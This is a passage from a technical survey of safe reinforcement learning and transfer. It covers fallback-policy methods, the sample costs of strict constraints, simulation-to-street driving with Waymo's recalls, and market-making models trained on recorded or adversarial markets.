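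These results are encouraging, but the car used five neural networks in place of the Gaussian process, and Vignola and colleagues state that their theorems do not cover this version. The number of episodes is also small. Even 225 episodes without a violation would rule out only violation rates above about 1.3%, and the policy kept changing throughout.

### Starting from a cautious policy

SOOPER, an algorithm by Wendl and colleagues, relies on a cautious fallback policy for its safety guarantee. Before the agent tries an action, SOOPER adds the safety cost so far to a deliberately high estimate of the cost still to come if the agent takes that action and then follows the fallback. If the total is below the budget for the episode, the agent may take the action. Otherwise, the fallback chooses the action.

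Suppose the budget is 10 and there is no discounting. The agent has used 4, and the estimate for a new action followed by the fallback is 5. The total of 9 is within the budget, so the agent may take the action. Later it has used 7, and the estimate for another action followed by the fallback is 4. The total of 11 exceeds the budget, so the fallback takes over. The estimate includes a penalty wherever the learned model is uncertain, so the fallback takes over less often as the model improves.

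The agent plans its new policy inside the learned model, where mistakes harm nobody. A simulated episode ends whenever the fallback would have taken over, and the agent receives a cautious estimate of the reward the fallback would have earned. It therefore learns to avoid triggering the fallback if it can safely earn more reward on its own. A bonus for visiting uncertain states encourages it to explore.

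Wendl and colleagues trained fallback policies in simulators with the wrong physics and then let the agent learn under the correct physics. For example, the pole in one task had the wrong length, and the race car simulator did not model how tyres interact with the ground. Across five tasks, with five training runs each, SOOPER was the only method that stayed within the safety limit on average in every task. Its reward on each task was also at least about as high as that of any other method that stayed within the limit.

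In five training runs on a real race car, SOOPER earned roughly twice the reward of the fallback policy while keeping its average safety cost within the limit. The fallback policy came from a simulator, so this is successful transfer to a physical machine.

The fallback also made learning faster. In one simulated task, Wendl and colleagues halved the size of the goal the agent had to find. Agents that learned their main policy from scratch did not succeed within 200 episodes. An agent that started with a policy trained on the larger goal did succeed, and it learned faster when it also used that policy as its fallback than when its only fallback was to brake.

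In the simulated tests, the researchers usually estimated a policy's cost by averaging 128 runs. About 88% of such batches would not include a disaster that happens once in 1,000 runs, so the tests can show that the average cost was low but provide little evidence about rare disasters.

SOOPER's switching rule resembles shielding, in which a separate filter checks each action the agent proposes and blocks or replaces any that fail. The filter works with any learning algorithm. Trading limits and the validation layer in Waymo's cars work in a similar way. A simple filter that checks only the next step can fail. For example, a car speeding toward a bend may pass every check until even full braking cannot stop it in time. SOOPER's rule looks further ahead by predicting what would happen if the fallback took over, but it can still fail if the model or the fallback is flawed.

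### What strict limits cost in samples

Safety constraints can also raise the number of samples the agent needs. Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, studied this with a generative model. If the final policy may exceed the limit by up to $\varepsilon$, the worst case takes about as many samples as a task with no constraint:

$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}$$

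If the final policy must meet the limit exactly and still come within $\varepsilon$ of the best reward, the number rises to

$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^5\,\zeta^2\,\varepsilon^2}$$

The safety margin $\zeta$ is the gap between the limit and the expected cost of the safest possible policy. Dividing the second formula by the first gives the price of strictness, $1/((1-\gamma)^2\zeta^2)$. At $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\zeta = 0.5$, it is $1/(0.01 \times 0.25)$, or 400. The price depends heavily on the margin, which can be as large as 10 at this discount factor:

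| Safety margin | 10 | 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Times as many samples | 1 | 4 | 100 | 400 | 10,000 |

These figures ignore constants and logarithms. The increase arises because the agent has to aim slightly below the limit to allow for errors in its estimates, which reduces its reward. It can lower its expected cost by following the safest policy some of the time. When $\zeta$ is small, even the safest policy's expected cost is only slightly below the limit, so the agent has to follow that policy often and may lose a lot of reward.

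To keep that loss within $\varepsilon$, the agent must estimate costs to within about $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)\zeta$. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, this tolerance is 0.025, which is 20 times finer than before. Since the number of samples grows with the square of the precision, the agent needs 400 times as many. The small task in the earlier example would need 8 billion samples instead of 20 million.

A developer can avoid many of these extra samples by giving up some reward. If the developer lowers the limit by $\varepsilon$ and then allows a violation of up to $\varepsilon$, the policy stays within the original limit and needs no extra samples, provided the margin is larger than $\varepsilon$. The loss of reward is modest if the margin is wide.

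Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, show that the same $1/\zeta^2$ factor applies when the agent has to reach each state by acting, and they give an algorithm that achieves it up to logarithmic terms. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) proves a lower bound with the same factor for tasks where a policy is judged by its average reward per step, so the factor is not specific to discounted rewards.

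None of these results makes the learning itself safe. In Liu, Li and Yang's online algorithm, "zero violation" describes only the final policy, which picks at random from all the policies used in training. If half of those policies have no expected cost and half have twice the permitted cost, the final policy meets the limit exactly, but the agent broke the limit in half its training episodes. If each sample is a real trial with a fixed risk of harm, learning a strictly safe policy could hurt 400 times as many people as learning one that may exceed the limit slightly.

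### The conflict between optimism and safety

Methods that protect learning speed assume the best about an uncertain action, while methods that protect people assume the worst. Lipschitz RMax, for example, tries an action whenever it might be the best one. Suppose the best dose so far has a benefit of 6, and an untried dose has a benefit between 2 and 9 and a harm between 0 and 8. Lipschitz RMax would give the new dose because its benefit could be as high as 9. If the limit on harm is 5, a safe exploration method would rule it out because its harm could be as high as 8.

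An agent can explore safely by being optimistic about rewards and pessimistic about costs. SOOPER does this, and so does the method of Murali and colleagues, which is optimistic about rewards only inside its certified set. But this approach loses the guarantee of Lipschitz RMax, which assumes the agent is free to try any promising action. If the best dose lies beyond what the agent can certify as safe, the agent may never try it, while ordinary RMax would have found it.

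A fairer comparison would be with an agent that has no transferred knowledge but obeys the same safety limit. If that agent knew nothing, it could not start exploring. *ActSafe* (2024) calls safe exploration without any assumptions about the system an ill-posed problem. The method of Brogat-Motte and colleagues needs only one control setting that the designer knows to be safe, but it cannot start without one. Researchers therefore have no clear baseline for negative transfer until they decide the minimum that the agent should know.

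Some of this minimum can come from the target task itself. For example, a parked car is safe, and a doctor may know a dose that a patient already tolerates. To go much beyond these starting points, developers usually rely on transferred knowledge. *ActSafe* suggests obtaining the initial safe policies from a simulator or recorded demonstrations, and Vignola and colleagues suggest the same sources for their initial model.

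Misjudging how similar two tasks are can then undermine both kinds of guarantee. Suppose a fallback policy has an expected cost of 2 in a simulator, and the designer assumes that costs and rewards in the real task differ from the simulator's by at most 1. The fallback then appears safe under a budget of 4. But if the difference can be as large as 3, its real cost may be 5, which exceeds the budget. The same mistake can lead Lipschitz RMax to set its upper bounds too low and dismiss the best action.

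### Whether anyone can check the assumptions

Critics can object that nobody can confirm the assumptions behind these guarantees in practice. No instrument measures the true $L$ of a road or a patient. Data can refute a value of $L$, as when two neighbouring states have safety values that differ by 3 and $L$ was assumed to be 2. But the agent collects data only where it already considers itself safe. It may find no contradiction there and still be wrong about the first state outside that region, where the safety value may drop suddenly.

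Brogat-Motte and colleagues' method requires limits on how irregular the safety function is. They point out that a designer who does not know these limits can overestimate them. The agent then stays safe but explores more slowly.

In the rover example, the rover can certify states up to 1.25 away from the known state when $L = 2$, but only up to 0.5 away when $L = 5$. If neighbouring states are 1 apart, the rover at $L = 5 $ cannot certify any of them from that state until better measurements raise $l(s')$ enough, which may never happen. Overestimating $L$ therefore works best when the known states are well above the threshold, since near the threshold it can stop learning altogether.

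Another option is to estimate the limit on irregularity from data, so that the designer doesn't have to guess it. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) uses an estimate that is high enough with a stated probability, and it does not need a Lipschitz constant. The safety proof still depends on the estimate being high enough, and the agent still needs a safe place to start.

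Some violations of the assumptions also do little damage. SOOPER's proof assumes that random disturbances of a particular form are added to the next state. Wendl and colleagues instead disturbed the agent's actions by up to 0.25 on a scale from −1 to 1. The fallback policies had not been trained with these disturbances, but the average cost stayed within budget on all five simulated tasks. They attribute this to the caution of the fallback policies, so the result may not hold for a fallback that is only just safe.

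The objection is strongest when a developer treats a theorem as proof that a product is safe, and weaker when the developer uses the theorem to decide what to test. An inspector can find little to examine in a claim that a car "explores safely", but can measure whether its braking distance changes by at most a stated amount per degree of temperature. Testing also relies on assumptions, chiefly that future conditions will resemble those of the test.

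At least one assumption, that someone can return the system to a starting state after each learning episode, is easy to check. SOOPER and the method of Vignola and colleagues both rely on it, and both groups leave learning without resets to future work. Researchers can carry a model car back to the starting line. Brogat-Motte and colleagues note that operators can often reset a chemical reactor only early in a batch, before irreversible reactions occur. A doctor cannot return a patient to the condition they were in before treatment.

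## Autonomous driving: from simulator to street

Driving agents can do most of their trial and error in a simulator. The behavior they learn there must then work on real streets, which differ from the simulation in ways nobody can fully list in advance.

### How Waymo trains its driving software

Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs driverless taxis in American cities. Its December 2025 post, *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, describes three systems. The Driver plans the car's path, the Simulator generates traffic for the Driver to practise in, and the Critic evaluates its driving. All three derive from one model that is too large to run in a car, so Waymo trains smaller models to imitate it.

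Training runs in two loops. In the inner loop, the Driver acts in the Simulator, receives rewards and penalties, and improves through RL. In the outer loop, the Critic searches records of the fleet's real-world trips for poor driving, and Waymo generates a better alternative for each case and adds it to the training data. Waymo then tests the revised Driver in the Simulator and releases it only after a safety review finds no unreasonable risk. On the road, a separate validation layer checks the trajectories that the Driver proposes, much as a shield does.

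Under this arrangement, the cars don't try uncertain actions with passengers aboard just to learn what happens. They still meet situations that nobody simulated, where whatever a car does is in effect a first attempt, but Waymo does the learning later and elsewhere. Most of the remaining risk therefore comes from transfer. A working policy may fail when it moves from the Simulator to the street, or from Phoenix to San Francisco.

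Waymo argues that no amount of simulation can replicate the range of situations its cars meet when they drive on their own. The company uses this argument to show the value of its real-world mileage, but the argument also implies that every release faces situations missing from its simulated training.

The shared model also creates a risk that all three systems will fail in the same situation. If it represents some kind of temporary road closure badly, the Simulator may not generate realistic closures, the Driver may not learn to handle them, and the Critic may not detect the Driver's errors. Waymo presents the shared model as a strength because improving it can help all three systems. The post gives no figures on how often they share a mistake.

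### How far simulation alone can go

Researchers at Apple (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) tested how well an agent can learn to drive without any real driving data. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, they used self-play, in which every other road user is a copy of the agent. Their simulator, Gigaflow, ran 360,000 times faster than real time. A full training run covered 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on a single machine with eight graphics processors. They quote a cost of under $5 per million kilometres, which works out to less than $8,000 for the whole run.

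The simulated world had only eight maps and 136 kilometres of road. To prepare the agent for other places, the researchers stretched, skewed and mirrored the maps at random. They also gave each copy of the agent its own mix of rewards for reaching its goal, avoiding collisions, staying in lane and obeying signals. Some copies drove cautiously, others tended to run red lights, and a few drove against traffic. No copy had access to another's reward mix, so each had to be ready for all of these behaviours. This technique, called domain randomisation, varies the source task so widely that the target may look like one more variation.

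The researchers then tested one policy, with no further training, on three benchmarks. CARLA stages hazards along a route, while nuPlan and Waymax recreate scenes recorded in real traffic. The policy beat the best specialised system on each. Its training maps were variants of CARLA's, so the roads in the CARLA test may have been closer to its training data than the traffic was.

On nuPlan, the policy had 15 collisions in 1,118 scenarios, and on Waymax it had 187 in 44,097. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues reviewed every collision and judged that the policy caused only five, all on Waymax, and could have avoided them. Most of the others happened because the benchmark started a scene with vehicles or people already overlapping, or steered another car into the policy's car. This was their own assessment, but they released videos of all the failures for others to check.

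Even by that generous count, the policy did far worse on Waymax than among its own copies, where it averaged 3 million kilometres between incidents. Each Waymax scenario covers less than 100 metres, so five avoidable collisions in 44,097 scenarios means one for every 880 kilometres or less. The comparison is unfair to the policy because the recorded scenes include many merges and difficult turns, but an agent's record among copies of itself is still a poor guide to how it will perform around other drivers.

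The agent also received the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles directly, whereas a real car has to work them out from its sensors. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) narrows this gap by training on rendered camera views. It reports the best result so far on HUGSIM, a benchmark in which the car's actions affect what it sees next. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes an attempt to build on Gigaflow's approach, with the long-term aim of driving in the Estonian city of Tartu. The resulting policies did not reach Gigaflow's performance.

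### Learning to drive among people

Agents that practise only with copies of themselves can learn habits that work well with the copies but badly with people. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, using a reward of +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. An agent trained on this reward alone may learn to drive through narrow gaps where a person would wait.

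Their remedy is to train one policy to imitate a small amount of recorded human driving, freeze that policy, and then train the main agent by self-play with a penalty for departing from the imitator's choices. The penalty applies in the states the agent visits, so the human data can influence the agent even in scenes no person drove through.

The researchers tested the policies on 10,000 new scenarios, first among copies of the same policy and then among replayed recordings of human drivers. An at-fault collision is one that the agent's driving caused.

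| Training | Human data | Collisions among copies | At-fault collisions among recorded people | Left the road among recorded people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | none | 1.0% | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| Self-play with imitator | 10 minutes | 1.0% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Self-play with imitator | 30 minutes | 0.2% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Self-play with imitator | 3 hours | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Imitation with fine-tuning in simulation | 52 days | 6.1% | 1.6% | 1.1% |

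Half an hour of human driving data cut at-fault collisions by two thirds but more than doubled how often the agent left the road. With only ten minutes of data, the overall collision rate among recorded people, whoever was at fault, rose from 2.7% to 3.9%. By that measure the transfer was negative, although at-fault collisions fell. An imitator trained on so little data probably drives poorly, and the penalty pulls the agent toward the imitator's mistakes.

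The people in these tests are recorded, so they can't brake for the agent or wave it through. The tests therefore measure whether the agent's driving fits around human driving, but not how real drivers would respond to it.

### Cautious adaptation with a teacher

If a simulator can't fully prepare an agent, the agent has to adapt in the target task, and it should do so carefully. Zhang, Cheung and colleagues proposed this early on in *Cautious Adaptation for Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings* (2020). Their method, CARL, has an agent practise in varied settings where failure is harmless and learn how uncertain its predictions are. When the agent moves to a setting where failure is harmful, it plans pessimistically, avoiding actions that might end badly.

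In their June 2026 lane-changing study, Huang and colleagues used a second policy, the teacher, as the source of caution. They first trained the teacher with SAC in a simpler highway simulation that rewarded it only for covering distance. The target task was to move to the rightmost lane in busier traffic, with rewards for speed and for reaching that lane and a penalty for crashing. A new policy, the student, trained on this task for 500,000 simulated steps with the teacher's help.

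The safety cost depends on the time gap to nearby vehicles:

$$c = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{\text{distance}}{1.2\text{ s} \times \text{speed}}\right)$$

At 20 metres per second, the cost is zero for a gap of 24 metres or more and 0.25 for a gap of 18 metres. When the cost exceeds a threshold, the teacher takes over for the rest of the episode. The teacher reacts only after the student has come too close to another vehicle, whereas SOOPER estimates the future cost before it allows an action.

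Three mechanisms control how much the student depends on the teacher:

- The takeover threshold adjusts itself. In the best-performing setting, the target is for the teacher to act in 5% of steps. If it has recently acted in 15%, the threshold falls by 0.05 and the teacher steps in sooner. If it has acted in only 3%, the threshold rises by 0.01 and the student gets more freedom.
- The student pays a penalty for actions the teacher would rarely choose, and the penalty grows when the student is exceeding its cost limit. At a penalty weight of 0.1, an action that the teacher takes half the time costs 0.07, while one it takes 1% of the time costs 0.46.
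- Experience from the teacher's takeovers counts for less if the student would hardly ever have acted that way. If the teacher chose an action with probability 0.5 and the student would have chosen it with probability 0.1, the example gets a fifth of the normal weight.

Huang and colleagues compared the student with four alternatives. Two learned without a teacher, using PPO or SAC with a limit on expected cost. A third started from the teacher's policy and fine-tuned it. The fourth, EPGO, is an existing method in which an expert steps in during training. The researchers ran 100 test episodes for each of several random seeds in simulated traffic, and also tested the policies among vehicles replayed from recordings of US Highway 101 in California. The table gives the share of episodes that ended in a crash:

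| Method | Light traffic | Medium traffic | Heavy traffic | Recorded traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues' student | 1% | 1% | 2% | 9% |
| EPGO | 1% | 3% | 4% | 11% |
| Fine-tuned teacher | 2% | 3% | 5% | 10% |
| PPO, no teacher | 5% | 5% | 6% | 15% |
| SAC, no teacher | 6% | 8% | 9% | 39% |

The student's headline result, 75% fewer crashes than PPO, comes from simulated traffic. In recorded traffic, the student has 40% fewer crashes than PPO and is only one percentage point better than simple fine-tuning. Its crash rate is also at least four times its rate in simulation. Some of those crashes may have been unavoidable because the recorded cars could not react, but the increase suggests that a change of traffic can greatly affect a policy's safety even before it is tested on a real road.

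Whether fine-tuning caused negative transfer depends on the measure. In recorded traffic, the fine-tuned agent earned less reward than SAC without a teacher (42.8 against 44.9), but it crashed about a quarter as often.

The clearest sign of harm comes from a test that removed all three mechanisms and kept only a teacher that intervened by a fixed rule. The student in that test crashed in 34% to 39% of episodes in simulated traffic, compared with 5% to 9% for agents that never had a teacher, and it earned less reward. The learning algorithms may differ in other ways, so the comparison is an imperfect test of negative transfer, but the size of the gap suggests that a badly managed teacher can be much worse than none. This may be because a student whose teacher always takes over in danger gets little practice at handling it alone. Restoring everything except the self-adjusting threshold still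 left crash rates of 6% to 9%.

Tested alone in medium traffic, the teacher crashed in 1% of episodes, the same as the fully trained student, while an untrained student crashed in 75%. The trained student outperformed the teacher mainly in speed and reward, averaging 21.8 metres per second compared with the teacher's 18.8. A developer who cared only about avoiding crashes in that setting could have kept the teacher and skipped the exploration.

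Huang and colleagues make no claim that their agent formally satisfies its cost limit. Their theorem instead bounds the difference in total reward between the teacher and the combined policy that acts during training:

$$\text{difference} \le \frac{\sqrt{2}\,(1-\omega)\,R_{\max}\sqrt{-\log\delta}}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

$R_{\max}$ is the largest reward per step, $\delta$ is the lowest probability the student gives to any action, and $\omega$ is the share of the disagreement between teacher and student that occurs in states where the teacher is in control. With the study's discount factor of 0.99 and a $\delta$ of 0.01, the bound is about $30{,}000 \times (1-\omega)R_{\max}$. No two policies can differ by more than $100R_{\max}$, so the bound is informative only if $\omega$ is above about 99.7%. A teacher that acts in 5% of steps is unlikely to reach that. The evidence for the method is therefore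 almost entirely experimental. Even a 1% chance of crashing per episode is far too high for a public road.

### The record on real streets

Waymo's fleet provides much more evidence about real roads than any of these experiments. On 24 September 2026, Waymo reported results from more than 270 million driverless miles through the end of June, in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco. By its own analysis, its cars were involved in 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have been, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. They had 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, 86% fewer involving cyclists and 82% fewer involving motorcyclists. The overall 82% reduction amounts to 841 fewer injury crashes, which implies that Waymo's cars had about 185 and human drivers would have had about 1,025.

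Waymo produced these comparisons of its own cars, but outsiders have some means of checking them. Quartz (2026), reporting on an earlier version with similar results, noted that the research had been peer reviewed, that it included work with the reinsurer Swiss Re, and that the fleet's crash data go to federal safety authorities. Analysts pointed out that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. Waymo also uses human crash rates on surface streets as its benchmark, so the comparison provides little evidence about freeways.

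For injuries, this strongly supports the view that testing and engineering can make such a system safe without a theorem about learning. The evidence on deaths is weaker. Waymo's total mileage is close to the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated would be needed even with no deaths, but Waymo has updated its software many times over those miles.

The analysis also covers only five of the areas where Waymo now operates. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) puts the total at 15 cities and describes an expansion process that includes closed-course trials and phased testing on public roads. In July 2026, Waymo was preparing to drive without a specialist on board in Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa, and planned to carry only employees at first. It was also moving its newest software to a different car, the Hyundai IONIQ 5, with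 a specialist present. Road layouts and driving habits vary between cities, and a different car may not respond to commands in the same way. Testing in stages limits the damage if either difference matters more than expected.

### An update that changed how cars behaved near school buses

A self-driving car's performance can also get worse in places where it already operates. In December 2025, Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles because some of them had driven past stopped school buses. Waymo gave its account to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

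Waymo had designed its cars to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. This feature had not caused cars to move off too early after stopping for school buses until a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicted other road users' intentions. The software then sometimes classified a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The car drove on to clear the way while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out.

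Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September. The first known case was on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a bus and then continued past it. Engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events. Waymo began installing a fix on 5 November and had it in every affected car by 17 November. It knew of 12 traffic citations related to the behaviour and no collisions.

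In that account, Waymo does not attribute the fault to RL. It uses RL to train the Driver but does not explain how it developed the new prediction method. The update damaged an existing behaviour, which can happen in any complex software, whether or not it learns. The case isn't an example of negative transfer as this field defines it, because nobody compared the updated system with one that had learned without the earlier knowledge.

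This case is still relevant to guarantees, because a developer would want some assurance that an update leaves safe behaviour intact. SafeAdapt offers this for small grid worlds, but certifying the yielding feature alone would not have helped here, because the feature was already in place and the change was in the predictions it received. A useful guarantee would have had to cover the prediction method and the feature together.

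Crash statistics would not have revealed the fault either, since no car hit anyone. Waymo found it only after the release was on public roads, by monitoring how its cars behaved there.

More incidents followed the fix. The school district in Austin, Texas, reported cars passing its buses on 12 and 14 January 2026. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the National Transportation Safety Board, describes the first. An empty Waymo car stopped for a bus that was picking up students. It then sent a message to a remote assistant in Michigan, a person who advises the cars from a distance, asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

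This failure differs from the one in the recall because the software requested help. The car had stopped, and it moved again after a person gave it the wrong answer, which counts against the view that a person in charge can make up for an unproven system. Investigators have not yet determined the probable cause. Five human drivers also passed the bus that morning.

### Closed lanes on freeways

Waymo's 2026 recalls involve situations that its cars had not learned to handle reliably. In May, the company filed NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) because cars on faster roads might slow down for a flooded lane but not stop. In June, it recalled 3,871 vehicles that could enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed.

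NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 cases of Waymo cars driving into construction zones. In April, six cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps and into planned roadworks. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars learned of closures and responded to them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. According to Waymo, the system had failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

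Waymo's cars went back to the freeways on 25 June with new software that was better at spotting construction zones, gave them more priority over other hazards, and slowed the cars when they might be inside one. Waymo had also given remote assistants more ability to help.

The problem came back in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. Another car tried to overtake police who were slowing traffic on a freeway, and briefly drove on the shoulder. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November, calling its driverless operations there an imminent hazard to public safety. Waymo then stopped freeway driving in all its markets. Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After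 A Series Of Incidents* that this was the second halt in California that year.

Two more recalls followed in November, each apparently covering the whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One was for cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand, a problem Waymo had already fixed when it filed the recall. The other was for cars that drove in closed freeway lanes. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the 11 incidents in closed lanes.

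Those incidents took place over about 40 days, as did the 13 in spring. The counts alone don't show whether the June update helped, because that also depends on how many freeway miles the cars drove in each period. But the update was clearly not enough, even though Waymo knew exactly what kind of situation it had to fix.

As with the school buses, Waymo does not attribute the construction-zone failures to RL in its June filing. They look more like a gap in what the system had learned to recognise and how it ranked competing dangers. One would expect such a gap when training leaves out or misrepresents part of the real task, but Waymo does not explain in the filing how it had trained the cars for roadworks.

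The seven entries on one day in May also show a weakness in the statistics of testing. The rule of three assumes that trials are independent, so that one car's failure doesn't make another's more likely. But cars that run the same software tend to make the same mistake in the same place, so a fleet can go millions of miles without a failure and then have several within hours. Even a large number of test miles on roads without closures provides little evidence about how the cars will behave on a night when a crew closes a lane.

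Rivers reports that Waymo still had no final fix for closed lanes at the end of November. As an interim measure, it kept its cars off freeways altogether.

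## Market making: from past prices to live trading

Prices respond to a trading agent's own orders, and records of past trading do not show how they would have responded. Apart from this problem, market making seems like the easiest field in which to use RL safely, because a trading firm can train an agent on years of recorded prices and switch it off within seconds without putting anyone in physical danger.

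### How a market maker makes and loses money

A market maker quotes a bid, the price at which it will buy an asset, and a higher ask, the price at which it will sell. The gap between them is the spread. A firm that buys one unit at its bid of 99 and sells one at its ask of 101 earns 2, whatever the asset is worth.

Buyers and sellers rarely arrive in equal numbers, so the firm builds up an inventory, which is negative if it has sold more than it owned. With an inventory of 5, it loses 5 each time the price falls by 1. It also faces adverse selection, the risk that the people who want to trade know something it doesn't. Suppose the price is 100 and four buyers each pay the ask of 101. Three have no special information, and the firm earns 1 from each. The fourth knows the price is about to reach 104, so the firm loses 3 on that sale, which cancels its profit from the other three. A wider spread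 would give the firm more protection, but ordinary customers would go to its rivals.

According to *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making on Prediction-Market Order Books* (2026), Chan and Shelton first treated this job as an RL problem in 2001. In MDP terms, the state includes the inventory, the time left and whatever the agent can see of other people's orders. The action is a pair of quotes. The transition probabilities cover price moves and the arrival of traders, who may react to those quotes. A typical reward is

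$$\text{reward} = \Delta W - \zeta q^2$$

where $\Delta W$ is the change in the firm's wealth (its cash plus its inventory at the current price), $q$ is the inventory and $\zeta$ sets the penalty for holding it. At $\zeta = 0.01$, an inventory of 5 costs 0.25 at every step.

### When a calm market turns volatile

Much of this research builds on a model that Avellaneda and Stoikov published in 2008. In their model, the market maker centres its quotes on a reservation price, which is what the asset is worth to a firm that already holds some of it:

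$$r = s - q\gamma\sigma^2(T-t)$$

Here $s$ is the market price, $\sigma$ the volatility and $T-t$ the time left until trading ends. In this formula $\gamma$ is the risk aversion, not the discount factor.

The formula comes from counting half of $\gamma$ times the variance of the inventory's value as a cost to the firm. For $q$ units, that variance over the remaining time is $q^2\sigma^2(T-t)$. With a price of 100, a volatility of 2, $\gamma = 0.1$ and one unit of time left, the cost is 5 for an inventory of five units, 7.2 for six and 3.2 for four. A firm with five units should therefore pay at most 97.8 for a sixth, which adds 2.2 to the cost. Selling one saves 1.8, so it should accept anything above 98.2. The reservation price is the midpoint, 98.

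| | Volatility 2 | Volatility 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk cost of five units | 5 | 20 |
| Most the firm should pay for a sixth | 97.8 | 91.2 |
| Least it should accept for one it holds | 98.2 | 92.8 |
| Reservation price | 98 | 92 |

An agent that learned in the calm market might bid 97 with this inventory. If volatility doubles and it keeps the same policy, it pays 5.8 more per unit than the unit is worth to it after allowing for risk. An agent trained from scratch in the volatile market would have learned to bid lower, so this is negative transfer caused by a change in dynamics. It can go unnoticed for a while if the price happens to rise, because a few profitable days would hide the doubling of the standard deviation of the inventory's value from 10 to 20.

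### What recorded prices leave out

Avellaneda and Stoikov assumed that the firm knows the market's volatility and other properties. An RL agent can learn them from experience, and the easiest experience to get is an archive of past prices and orders. But the archive contains only what other traders did when the agent wasn't there. If the agent replays a day and bids slightly more than anyone did at the time, nobody can tell from the archive whether rivals would have raised their bids too, or whether sellers would have taken the new bid as a sign of demand and asked for more.

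The error can turn a profit into a loss. In the Avellaneda–Stoikov model, trades on each side arrive at a rate of $Ae^{-k\delta}$, where $\delta$ is the distance between the quote and the market price. With the usual values of $A = 140$ and $k = 1.5$, an agent that ignores risk earns the most at a distance of $1/k$, or about 0.67. It then makes about 52 trades on each side per unit of time and earns about 69 from both sides together.

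Yang and Xu (2026), in *Robust Market Making with Hawkes Order Flow and Price Impact*, add a price impact, so each trade moves the price against the market maker. With an impact of 1 per trade, an agent that still quotes 0.67 from the mid-price loses 0.33 on every trade, or about 34 in total. It should quote 1.67 away, which would earn it about 15. An agent trained on recorded prices that ignore its own impact would learn to quote 0.67 away and would look profitable in every replay of those prices.

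A firm's own trading records show reactions only to the kinds of orders it placed, so researchers often use simulated traders who can respond. Cheridito and Weiss (2026), in *Multi-Level Market Making with Reinforcement Learning*, include some who trade on the current imbalance between buy and sell orders and others who follow its recent trend. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Market Making as a Stochastic Control* (2025) says one reason to train in a simulator is that historical data don't include the agent's impact on the market. But an agent trained in a simulator depends on the designer's guess about how traders behave.

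Old samples also become less representative as the market changes. Suppose half the days in an archive had a volatility of 2 and half had a volatility of 4. The average variance is 10, which gives a reservation price of 95 in the earlier example. That is too low for the calm market and too high for the volatile one. Doubling the archive would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be wrong for both markets. The sample counts from learning theory assume that all samples come from the same task, but a firm with billions of recorded orders may have very few from the market it faces today.

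The agent can try to work out which kind of market it is in. *Deep Learning of Robust Market Making under Regime-Switching Order Flow* (2026) uses a statistical filter to detect sudden changes in the sequence of buy and sell orders, because the agent's basic view of the market does not show which way the market is moving. Any such filter needs some orders placed after a change to detect it, and the agent trades on the wrong assumption until then.

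### Training against a hostile market

A developer who can't predict future market conditions can train the agent against the worst conditions in some range. *Robust Market Making via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Spooner and Savani, 2020) introduced this approach to market making. Spooner and Savani trained a market maker, which quoted prices, together with an adversary, which controlled market conditions and received the negative of the market maker's reward. At each of 200 steps, the adversary set the price drift (from −5 to 5), how often orders arrived ($A$, from 105 to 175), and how quickly trades became less frequent as quotes moved away from the price ($k$, from 1.125 to 1.875).

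They compared this with training in one fixed market and with training in markets whose settings they drew at random for each episode. They then tested every agent in 100,000 episodes of the fixed market. The Sharpe ratio here is average final wealth divided by its standard deviation, so a higher ratio means more profit per unit of risk.

| Training | Final wealth | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed market | 67.0 ± 12.0 | 5.57 |
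| Random markets | 66.7 ± 11.8 | 5.65 |
| Adversary controls order arrivals only | 66.9 ± 13.1 | 5.11 |
| Adversary controls $k$ only | 66.9 ± 12.7 | 5.27 |
| Adversary controls drift only | 65.5 ± 6.9 | 9.51 |
| Adversary controls all three | 65.1 ± 6.7 | 9.78 |
| Fixed market, with an inventory penalty | 63.4 ± 6.8 | 9.36 |

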